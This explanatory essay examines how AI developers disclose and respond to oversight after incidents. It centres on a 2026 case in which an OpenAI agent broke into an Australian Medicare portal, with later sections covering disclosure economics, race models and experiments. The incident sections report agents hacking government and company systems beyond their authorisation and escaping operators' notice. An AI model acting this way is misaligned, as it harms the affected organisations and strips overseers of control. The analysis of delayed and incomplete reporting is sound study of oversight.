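# How AI companies respond to oversight when their systems get out of control and money is at stake

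## The question and the terms

When an AI system does something its developer never authorised, the developer is often the only party that can reconstruct what happened. Its managers decide whom to tell, how much to say, how soon, and whether to stop work in the meantime. Regulators, courts and the people affected may depend on what the company discloses, and disclosure can cost the company money. The question is whether companies use this discretion to protect their own value in ways that harm the public.

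On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that works through a task by running commands and using websites) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the break-in on 10 September, 84 days later. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament, dates OpenAI's internal record of the break-in to 12 August or earlier. So OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for at most 55 days, and then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the agency. Did OpenAI wait those 29 days to protect itself, or was it slow for other reasons?

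### Definitions

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts on systems or people without authorisation. The Medicare break-in counts because it was unauthorised, even though OpenAI's review has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026).

*Loss of control* is a narrower term, meaning that an AI system acts outside what its operator authorised and the operator does not know or cannot promptly stop it. The loss need not be permanent, so the term covers an agent that runs unauthorised commands on a government server for an hour while nobody at the company notices. Developers often use the term "misalignment" instead, meaning that a system took actions its users did not intend. Misalignment includes actions that the operator sees and stops at once, which are not losses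 of control.

*Oversight* is the power of someone outside the company's management to obtain information, demand changes or impose penalties. Regulators, courts and parliamentary committees have this power in varying degrees, but an outside adviser whom the company may ignore does not. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers define the category by computing power or by revenue, so one law can cover a company that another does not.

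Two intervals measure how long the news takes. The *detection lag* runs from the incident to the company's learning of it, and the *notice lag* from that moment until the company tells the affected party or an authority. In the Medicare case the detection lag was at most 55 days and the notice lag at least 29, since 12 August is only the latest possible date for OpenAI's record. (Time zones add a wrinkle: by Australian clocks the agent got in early on 19 June, which brings the total to 83 days.)

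The notice lag ends when the company sends its message, so it excludes any delay by the recipient. In this case the government's delays were that Services Australia's staff found the email about a day and a half later, in a daily check of the inbox, and that the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The public learned of the break-in on 24 September, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

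### What a company can lose

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are listed companies, so anyone can buy their shares and bad news can move the price within minutes. Many of their disclosure duties under US securities law depend on materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies during the incidents of summer 2026. A private company has no daily share price, and its value is whatever investors agree to pay in a funding round or would pay in a flotation, the first sale of shares to the public. An incident does the most damage if it becomes known while such a deal is open. An outsider can measure how the market reacts to an incident at a listed company, although Alphabet's and Meta's advertising businesses may obscure the effect. For a private company, the dates of incidents, notices and funding talks matter more.

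A second source of loss is customers. Businesses pay developers for agents to work on their own files and accounts, and they have reason to hesitate once an agent has broken into a stranger's server. An incident can also set a developer back against its rivals by using up time and computing power. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 specialised processors, to search some 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. OpenAI also held back a version of its Astra model that had failed its safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Neither step would appeal to a company that cared only about the next quarter. But OpenAI took both after the incidents had drawn public attention, when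 another accident would have harmed it more than before, so the steps fit a concern for safety and a concern for the company's longer-term value about equally well.

A government can be a customer, partner and overseer of the same company. In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched "OpenAI for Australia", a national programme of infrastructure and training with local partners, and its first of the kind in the Asia-Pacific region. In *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, the Australian ministers Charlton, Chalmers and Ayres welcomed the accompanying investment and called capturing the economic opportunity a key pillar of the government's AI plan. So by June 2026 OpenAI had a relationship with the Australian government to protect, and the government wanted to keep the investment.

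It is less clear whether such a stake makes a company more or less likely to disclose an incident. A company that expects to deal with a government for years has a reason to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, but also a reason to admit it early, because later discovery would hurt the company more. Which reason is stronger depends largely on how likely discovery is. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before an Australian parliamentary committee that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without the company's email. That suggests OpenAI didn't mean to hide the break-in altogether, though it may still have taken longer to disclose it, or described it more blandly, than it had to.

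### Four forms of resistance

Companies can resist oversight by giving late notice, giving narrow or misleading descriptions, refusing access, and opposing rules politically. A company can do one of these things without the others. "Resist" here describes the effect on the overseer, whatever the company's motive.

Notice is late when a company takes longer to give it than it needed to establish that something had happened and who was affected. The affected party bears the consequences of the extra time. Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness in their portal was real, so anyone else who found it could presumably have exploited it throughout the time OpenAI took to notify the agency.

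A description is narrow when it leaves out or plays down facts that the recipient needs. In its email, OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords or keys that let a user into a system. Its apology, published at the end of September, listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved. Judging by that later account, the email was inaccurate on this point. It was misleading in the stronger sense only if the people who wrote it knew better, and a review that was still finding new information in September would explain the change just as well. OpenAI also used the email to offer Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, which would be odd if it meant to conceal the facts.

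Readers can disagree about tone even when they agree on the facts, so the facts a company omits are better evidence of whether it is underplaying an incident than the adjectives it uses. In July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership". Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed an attack, as Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). She has a point about "partnership", which is a strange word for the relationship between an intruder and its target. But the same announcement called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", a phrase that a company trying to minimize it would probably have avoided.

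Refusal of access means keeping documents, logs, staff or systems from an overseer who asks for them. The Australian inquiry wanted Altman as a witness, and OpenAI offered Kwon. This is at most a mild refusal, because the committee still got a senior executive who answered questions and apologised. The committee mainly lost publicity, since Altman would have drawn far more coverage, as The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Refusing to hand over the logs of the agent's run would be much more serious, because no witness could supply what they contain.

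Political opposition to rules covers lobbying, campaign money and lawsuits that aim to block, weaken or delay oversight. It usually happens well away from any single incident, so it is easy to overlook when studying how a company behaves in a crisis. At the Sydney hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Companies can easily say this while there is no draft rule with deadlines and fines, and their comments on particular clauses are a better guide to their position.

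Opposition to a given rule does not prove self-interest either. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, argues that rules which punish disclosure may lead companies to hide their problems, and that policy should above all maximise rapid disclosure (Buie-Moltz interviewed him for *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). The argument is reasonable, but a company with something to hide would also have reason to make it. His colleague Chris Parker adds a point the argument lacks, which is that in product recalls, incentives to come forward work alongside credible consequences for firms that fail to act.

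### Why notice comes late

Late notice has at least four possible explanations, and several can be true of one case.

The company may not have known. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a retrospective search of "billions" of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face incident in July. Ignorance explains the detection lag but not the notice lag. A company can also be to blame for its ignorance, because how much it knows depends on how much monitoring it pays for. If it runs agents on the open internet without watching them, it has in effect chosen to find out late. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. OpenAI could therefore have avoided some of the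 earlier detection lag, at least with the tools it had by October.

The company may still have been investigating. OpenAI first attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Waiting can be reasonable, because a wrong first report can send the recipient's staff after the wrong machine or cause a public scare about medical records that nobody touched. But the case for waiting weakens with every day that the hole stays open. The affected party also holds logs that the developer lacks, so an early call may speed up the investigation. Kwon conceded the point and said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform "even with partial information".

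OpenAI may have treated the matter as a technical one. Kwon told the committee that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to reach "the technical counterparts". People who find a computer security flaw ordinarily report it to a mailbox that the organisation sets up for such reports, and OpenAI sent its email to one. On this account, the people handling the case did not think of telling ministers, which would be a fault of organisation rather than a decision to withhold the information.

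Or the company may have been protecting its value. Managers might delay until a deal closes, a launch is over, or they have prepared a statement that makes the news seem less serious. Every frontier developer always has this motive, so the motive alone is not evidence that a company acted on it. This explanation also overlaps with the others. An investigation can last an extra two weeks because nobody with authority is in a hurry to end it, and the participants may sincerely say they spent that time checking the facts.

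### Evidence that would tell them apart

The length of a delay by itself does little to show which of the four explanations is right, because all four make a delay likely. Evidence is useful if it is likely under one explanation but not under another.

Dated internal records come closest to this. If OpenAI was investigating between 12 August and 10 September, there should be queries, test results and drafts from those weeks, and the notice should follow soon after the last of them. If it saw the break-in as a technical matter, the correspondence should stay among engineers. If it was protecting its value, there should be messages about investors, press coverage or upcoming meetings from the staff responsible for them. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, nine days before the email, and the break-in did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia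 report that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed in *Culmea ironiei*. This supports the technical explanation if nobody had briefed Altman by then, but if somebody had, that explanation is hard to sustain for the company's top management.

Guardian Australia also reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had worked on the email, so by September the matter had reached people other than engineers. But lawyers routinely review breach notices, and their involvement shows only that someone had thought about liability.

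Findings by a court or regulator that can compel documents and question witnesses under oath deserve more weight than a company's own account, which would be much the same under any of the four explanations. Even a witness who is trying to be accurate may not know the answer. A member of the committee asked Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, whether staff had used AI to write the email, a minor detail that was less than a month old. Kwon said he did not think so and offered to check. Within days, Guardian Australia reported that staff had used AI for some of the wording and formatting.

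A third kind of evidence comes from comparing how a company handles news that could hurt it with how it handles harmless news. Emails released by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that a representative with an OpenAI address sent officials draft press releases and a run sheet on 4 December 2025, the day before a joint announcement. OpenAI therefore knew how to reach officials directly, but nine months later it sent the bad news to a mailbox for tips from the public. The contrast is suggestive, but one team arranges launches and another reports security flaws, so the channels could differ even if OpenAI wasn't trying to protect anything.

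A fairer test would hold the team and the type of news constant. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If an investigator knew when OpenAI learned of each incident and when it sent each notice, they could check whether it took longer to report incidents that were likely to be more embarrassing, after allowing for the extra time needed to understand a serious break-in. The 48-hour notice to New South Wales would need separate treatment because it came after the prime minister had publicly rebuked the company, when another long silence would have harmed OpenAI more than speaking up.

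## What economic models and experiments say about withholding and racing

When a developer says nothing, outsiders have to guess whether its agents have caused trouble. Economists have studied what to infer from this kind of silence since 1981, when Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both considered a seller who knows something about a product that buyers cannot check for themselves. Both papers concluded that silence should fail to hide bad news, because buyers will assume the worst.

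Suppose a company's value depends on how well its systems have behaved, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and is known only to the company. If every company kept quiet, investors would pay the average, 50, for each of them. Every company worth more than 50 would then do better to publish its records. Investors would work out that the companies still keeping quiet are worth between 0 and 50, and would pay 25 for each of them. Companies worth between 25 and 50 would then have a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

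The result depends on conditions that often do not hold for AI incidents. A later article, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, attributes it to antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful and to disclosure that costs them nothing. But a developer that describes a break-in pays for the investigation and the lawyers, and may show other people how to repeat the attack. Outsiders must also know that there may be something to disclose. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a market in which some buyers do not know that a product might have a harmful effect, and found that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of such buyers grows. Services Australia was in the same position as those buyers in the summer of 2026. It had no particular reason to suspect that an OpenAI agent had been inside its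 statistics portal, so it could not infer anything from OpenAI's silence.

Firms in other industries do not act as if unravelling were reliable either. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association fought a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. If the 1981 argument held, all but the dirtiest restaurants would already have been displaying such information, and the association would have had little reason to fight the rule.

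### When outsiders cannot tell what the company knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that investors know whether a company has information. A company hiding bad news then looks the same as one with no news, so it can stay silent even if disclosure is free and nobody can lie.

The example from 0 to 100 shows how much silence survives. Let *p* be the probability that a company is informed, meaning that it knows its own value, and let *x* be the price that investors pay for a company that says nothing. An informed company speaks if it is worth more than *x* and keeps quiet if it is worth less. The silent companies are therefore a mixture of the uninformed, who are worth 50 on average, and the informed with values below *x*, who are worth *x*/2 on average. Investors pay the average of the mixture, which gives

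x = 100 × s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − p).

If *p* is 0.5, *x* is 41.4. Out of 100 companies, 50 know nothing and are worth 50 on average, and about 21 know that they are worth less than 41.4 and keep quiet. If *p* is 0.9, only companies that know they are worth less than 24.0 benefit from keeping quiet, and if *p* is 0.99, only those that know they are worth less than 9.1 do. As *p* approaches 1, the result approaches the 1981 result.

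For a frontier developer, *p* depends on monitoring. A company that watches its agents closely is more likely to know about a break-in, and outsiders who know this will judge its silence more harshly. In the example, 29% of silent companies are hiding something when *p* is 0.5, and 68% when it is 0.9. OpenAI's new real-time monitoring should have this effect, since it will be harder for the company to claim it didn't know next time.

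Better monitoring at first increases concealment, though, because more companies have bad news to hide. The number hiding it rises from about 21 in 100 when *p* is 0.5 to a peak of 25 when *p* is 0.75. It then falls to about 22 when *p* is 0.9, and reaches 9 only when *p* is 0.99. The monitoring also has to be public knowledge to reduce concealment. If a company quietly raised *p* to 0.9 while investors still believed it was 0.5, it could still collect 41.4 for its silence and would hide bad news in 37 cases out of 100.

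Companies also choose how much to monitor, and a duty to report can weaken their incentive to do so. Suppose investors believe *p* is 0.5 and disclosure is voluntary. A company that checks its own record expects to be worth 58.6 on average, because it can publish good news and withhold bad news. A company that does not check is worth 41.4, so checking is worth 17.2. If the law instead makes companies publish everything they know, and they all obey, silence shows only that a company has not checked, so investors value it at 50. A company that checks also expects to be worth 50 on average, so checking adds nothing to its expected value. Real monitoring has other benefits, such as stopping an agent before it does more damage. But a duty that covers only incidents a company already knows about rewards it for not finding out, so lawmakers would need to pair that duty with a requirement to monitor.

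### The decision to report

Investors set a price in these models, but a company deciding whether to report a particular incident also has to consider regulators, customers and the chance of being caught. Let *L* be what the company loses by reporting, *q* the chance that someone discovers the incident if it doesn't report, *F* the fine for failing to report, and *R* the extra loss it suffers for having concealed the incident, such as customers who leave because they no longer trust it. For a company that cares only about money, silence pays if

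L > q(L + F + R).

The left side is a certain loss, and the right side is a larger loss that may never happen. The company should report if *R* is greater than *L*(1 − *q*)/*q* − *F*.

Whether a company should report depends heavily on the chance of discovery. In an invented example, *L* is $10 billion and the fine is negligible. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, the company should report only if being caught concealing the incident would cost it more than an additional $23.3 billion (*R*). If the chance is 0.8, that threshold drops to $2.5 billion. A fine reduces the required *R* dollar for dollar, so a $10 million fine would barely change either threshold. No one has measured *L* or *R* for an AI incident of this kind.

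This calculation does not easily explain why OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in. The break-in might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, so *q* was probably low. If *q* was 0.05, *R* would have to be 19 times as large as *L* to make reporting worthwhile. OpenAI may have expected to lose little by reporting, or its staff may have thought they ought to tell the agency and not made this calculation.

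Self-interest alone could also explain disclosure. OpenAI had found incidents affecting more than 100 organisations. If each of 100 incidents had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one coming out would be 99.4%, and investigators who found one would look for others. This gives a company with many incidents a reason to disclose that a company with a single incident lacks.

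The calculation above assumes that the company never reports, whereas the dispute over OpenAI's conduct is mostly about delay. Suppose a company is about to close a funding round, and reporting afterwards would cost it $2 billion less than reporting now. If the chance of discovery in the intervening month is 5%, the fine and the extra loss for concealment must together exceed $38 billion to make immediate reporting cheaper. That is much more than the $23.3 billion in the earlier example, even though far less money is at stake, because the company needs to avoid discovery for only a month. A charge for lateness itself works much better. It would need to be only $1.9 billion if the company had to pay it whenever it reported late, even if nobody else had found the incident. However, an authority could impose such a charge only if it could establish when the company first knew.

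The inequality includes harm to the public only if that harm reaches the company through customers, fines or lawsuits. In principle, liability corrects this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed why this fails for a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the public $50 billion, a $200 million precaution that prevents it is worth buying, because it avoids an expected loss of $500 million. But a firm with assets of $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Such a firm also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that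 takes proper care then owes nothing and so has more to gain from taking care.

The same ceiling applies to punishment for concealment. If a company is worth *W* in total, then *L*, *F* and *R* together cannot exceed *W*, and staying silent makes financial sense whenever *q* is below *L*/*W*. With *L* at $10 billion, a company worth $20 billion would do better to keep quiet unless it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 50%, however severe the penalties are on paper. For a company worth $500 billion, even a 2% chance of discovery could be enough to deter concealment if exposure would destroy the company. Shavell's argument therefore applies more obviously to small developers than to the largest ones, at least for incidents on the scale of those in 2026. For a catastrophe that costs trillions, it applies to every developer, because all of them are too small to cover the losses. A regulator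 that holds back from using its powers would weaken the deterrent further.

### Two developers and a shared disaster

The usual worry about pausing work after an incident is that no firm can do it without being overtaken by a rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied when that worry is justified, using a model of two firms that care only about their own profits.

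Each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow with that firm's distance above the threshold. A pause does not remove the risk at once, because the firm's existing models remain dangerous until the threshold catches up. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

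Fudenberg and Koh compared racing with pacing, which means letting capability grow only as fast as safety. A firm that races gains capability faster than one that paces, by 1 − g per unit of time. If its rival's speed stays the same, the extra capability adds (1 − g)α to the growth of its profits. If both firms race, the rival's progress reduces that gain to (1 − g)(α − β). These two amounts are the cutoffs for the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety threshold the same expected loss as the actual rate, which may rise over time.

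If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and no agreement to pace from the threshold lasts. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times no longer makes sense, even against a rival that always races, and pacing can last. Between these two values, always racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

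One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in this middle range, with a hazard of 0.9 between dividing lines of 0.5 and 1 (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5). Two firms that start level on the threshold both do better by pacing, which earns them 0.400 each, measured against their initial profits, compared with 0.345 each if they race. But if one has a small lead and the other is going to race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the other draws level, about 1.5% less. Whether the firms pace or race therefore depends on what each expects the other to do, even when the danger and the technology are the same.

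In the pacing equilibrium, the follower keeps racing while the leader holds back, and they pace together once they are level. The leader accepts this because only the frontier creates danger, so its rival can catch up without adding any. If the leader is already somewhat above the safety threshold, it may stop completely, either at once or after racing a little further. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and would still be exposed to disaster while it waited. Faster progress in safety, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

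A leader can therefore pause purely out of self-interest, and the real pauses of 2026 may have been of this kind. The result also weakens the excuse that competition leaves no choice, because in the middle range a company may race only because it expects its rival to. However, this result depends on a disaster that ruins both firms. An ordinary incident such as the Medicare break-in mainly hurts the company whose agent caused it, and might even send customers to its rival. In the model, a company has no reason to slow down over such incidents.

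Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between the moment a firm develops a capability internally and the moment its rival can see it. During the delay, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot later erase. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, a firm that could race unseen forever would get 0.417 under their formula, compared with 0.400 from pacing. Pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units of time (the unit is arbitrary, so this does not translate into months). Pacing survives any delay if the danger is high enough, but fails with even a very short delay if the danger is low enough. Racing together is an equilibrium whatever the delay.

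Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay. In their model, firms can gain from this openness because each needs to know that the other is holding back. A company has much more reason to accept an evaluator if its rivals do the same than if it would be the first and only one.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that if governments set a low minimum safety standard, a product can end up less safe than with no standard at all. Their economic model covers partners in a supply chain, not rivals in a race. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some level, and an adapter then improves it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. Each pays for its own work,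 and the cost rises with the square of the improvement.

The numbers below apply their formulas to a simple case in which the two firms split the revenue equally and have the same costs.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Safety of finished product | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49, adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
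| Minimum of 0.5 for developer, 1.0 for adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.49 and binds only the adapter, the developer can stop its own safety work and leave the adapter to meet the minimum alone. The adapter accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any division of the revenue that leaves both firms a share, some minimum just below the unregulated level has this effect.

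Minimum safety requirements for both firms double the safety level and raise both profits. Each firm wanted the other to do more safety work, but neither could trust the other's promise, and the rule makes that promise binding. A company that calls for regulation may therefore mean it, even if it cares only about profit. But the developer in this example earns almost as much from the weak rule on its partner (0.245) as from the strict rule on both (0.250). An observer would therefore learn very little from its support for regulation in general, and much more from its view on who should carry the duty.

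The drop in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, and the result holds only if a safer product brings in more revenue. If customers cannot observe safety or do not care about it, the developer might do no safety work even without a rule, so the rule would have none to displace.

### People in a simulated race

All of these models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race for small amounts of real money. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each one to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 players.

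In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race ran for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

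Only players who won or tied for first place risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

Under these rules, two cautious players score more than two incautious ones at the higher risk levels. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. A player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe gets 5.4 points, so each has a reason to fear being the only cautious one.

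From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players were not. Players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

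The higher figure for the 10% group is weaker evidence than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

Players responded more clearly to each other. Among those who had just played Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The pattern held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last move. It is consistent with a defensive reaction, but because the experiment did not assign moves at random, it cannot establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

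The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each step they were behind. This estimate is barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. A new experiment designed to test the effect would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

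The game's rules could also produce a falling-behind effect. A player who loses cannot suffer a setback, so someone well behind can choose Unsafe with almost no risk. The risk becomes real only if the player catches up. A struggling AI company is in a partly similar position because it has less to lose than a successful one, but its agent can still break into a hospital's server, and the company would still have to answer for it.

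### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game and compared them with the human players. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it extends their work rather than independently checking it. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

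Human players varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, so averages hide much of the difference between them. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is much closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than what the human players did, since their choices hardly changed between 60% and 90%. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for humans and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano.

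In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues found some support for the falling-behind effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues point out that a player who often chooses Unsafe moves faster, so tends to end up in the lead. Position is therefore partly a result of earlier choices, which makes it hard to treat as a cause of choices, both here and in the human experiment.

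It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven they compared with humans. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37% of questions about the current state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. The seven models may do better, but their choices in the game don't show whether they understood it. Changing the description of the executive from cautious to risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Results this sensitive to a sentence in the prompt are poor evidence that a model has a fixed attitude to safety. They are no evidence about the company that trained it, so they don't show that Anthropic is more careful than Google.

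### From players to companies

In both experiments, a setback destroyed only the earnings of the player who suffered it and could not harm bystanders, so the games tested whether people gamble with their own money under competition. The question about AI companies is whether they protect their money at the public's expense. Someone who gambles with a £2 prize may or may not behave differently with other people's medical records. The players also had no customers, regulators or colleagues and could not talk to each other, while the heads of AI companies can negotiate in public.

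The models assume that each firm has a single decision-maker who knows the odds. At a real developer, engineers, lawyers and executives learn of an incident at different times and may never meet to compare *L* with *q*(*L* + *F* + *R*). According to Kwon's account of the Medicare break-in, nobody chose silence after weighing the costs, but the agency waited as long as if somebody had. The models can show that a company would have gained by waiting, but not that it waited for that reason.

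The inputs are also hard to measure. Nobody can observe the effective hazard of frontier AI, and a company is unlikely to publish its estimate of its chance of being caught. *L* is easier to estimate, at least for listed companies, because their share prices reflect what investors think an incident has cost after it becomes public.

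## What share prices and securities filings show about AI incidents

Researchers estimate *L*, the loss from admitting an incident, using an event study, which compares how a listed company's share price moved around the time of the news with how it would probably have moved without it.

They begin with a period before the news, often several months long, and work out how the share usually moves with the market. A share's return is the percentage change in its price over a day. A straight line through the daily figures gives

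expected return = a + b × market return,

where *a* is the share's average drift and *b* its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return on any day is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news (the event window) gives the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose *a* is zero, *b* is 1.2, and an invented company's incident becomes public on a day when the market rises.

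| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Day of the news | +1.0% | +1.2% | −3.0% | −4.2% |
| Day after | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −5.5%. If the company was worth $500 billion, its shareholders lost about $27.5 billion. In case the news leaked, the window opens a day early, as it did in *Analysing The Impact Of A DDoS Attack Announcement On Victim Stock Prices* (2018), a study of attacks that flood a website with traffic.

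Share prices also move for no visible reason, so the researcher has to estimate how often a fall of this size happens by chance. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, its three-day total varies by about 2.6 points, and a move of 5.5 points or more would occur about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that abnormal returns follow a bell curve. The researchers who studied the flooding attacks avoided that assumption by comparing the actual abnormal returns with five million random combinations of past ones.

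The noise can hide large losses at the largest AI companies. A $10 billion loss is only 0.25% of the value of a $4 trillion company. With the same daily variation, a researcher would have to average more than 400 such incidents to distinguish the loss from chance. An incident may therefore have cost Alphabet billions even if its share price did not visibly react.

An AI incident's effect on a developer's share price is also harder to measure because the incident can move rivals' shares. According to *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a guide for lawyers and expert witnesses by the consultancy Brattle, analysts typically adjust for movements in the industry as well as the market. If investors respond to one developer's rogue agent by expecting tighter rules for everyone, rivals' shares fall too, and subtracting the industry's return understates the developer's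 loss. If investors expect customers to switch to rivals, rivals' shares rise, and the subtraction overstates the loss.

### What the price studies found

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, used an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced firm value. They also examined the roles of industry, company size, timing and failure type. Size should matter at least arithmetically, since a $100 million loss is 10% of the value of a $1 billion company but 0.0025% of the value of a $4 trillion one.

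We would expect a negative average if managers have a financial reason to keep failures quiet. But a service failure mostly hurts customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The agency whose portal OpenAI's agent broke into was not paying OpenAI for that agent's work, so OpenAI could not lose it as a customer. The 120 failures are therefore better evidence of what companies lose by disappointing customers than of what they lose by harming strangers.

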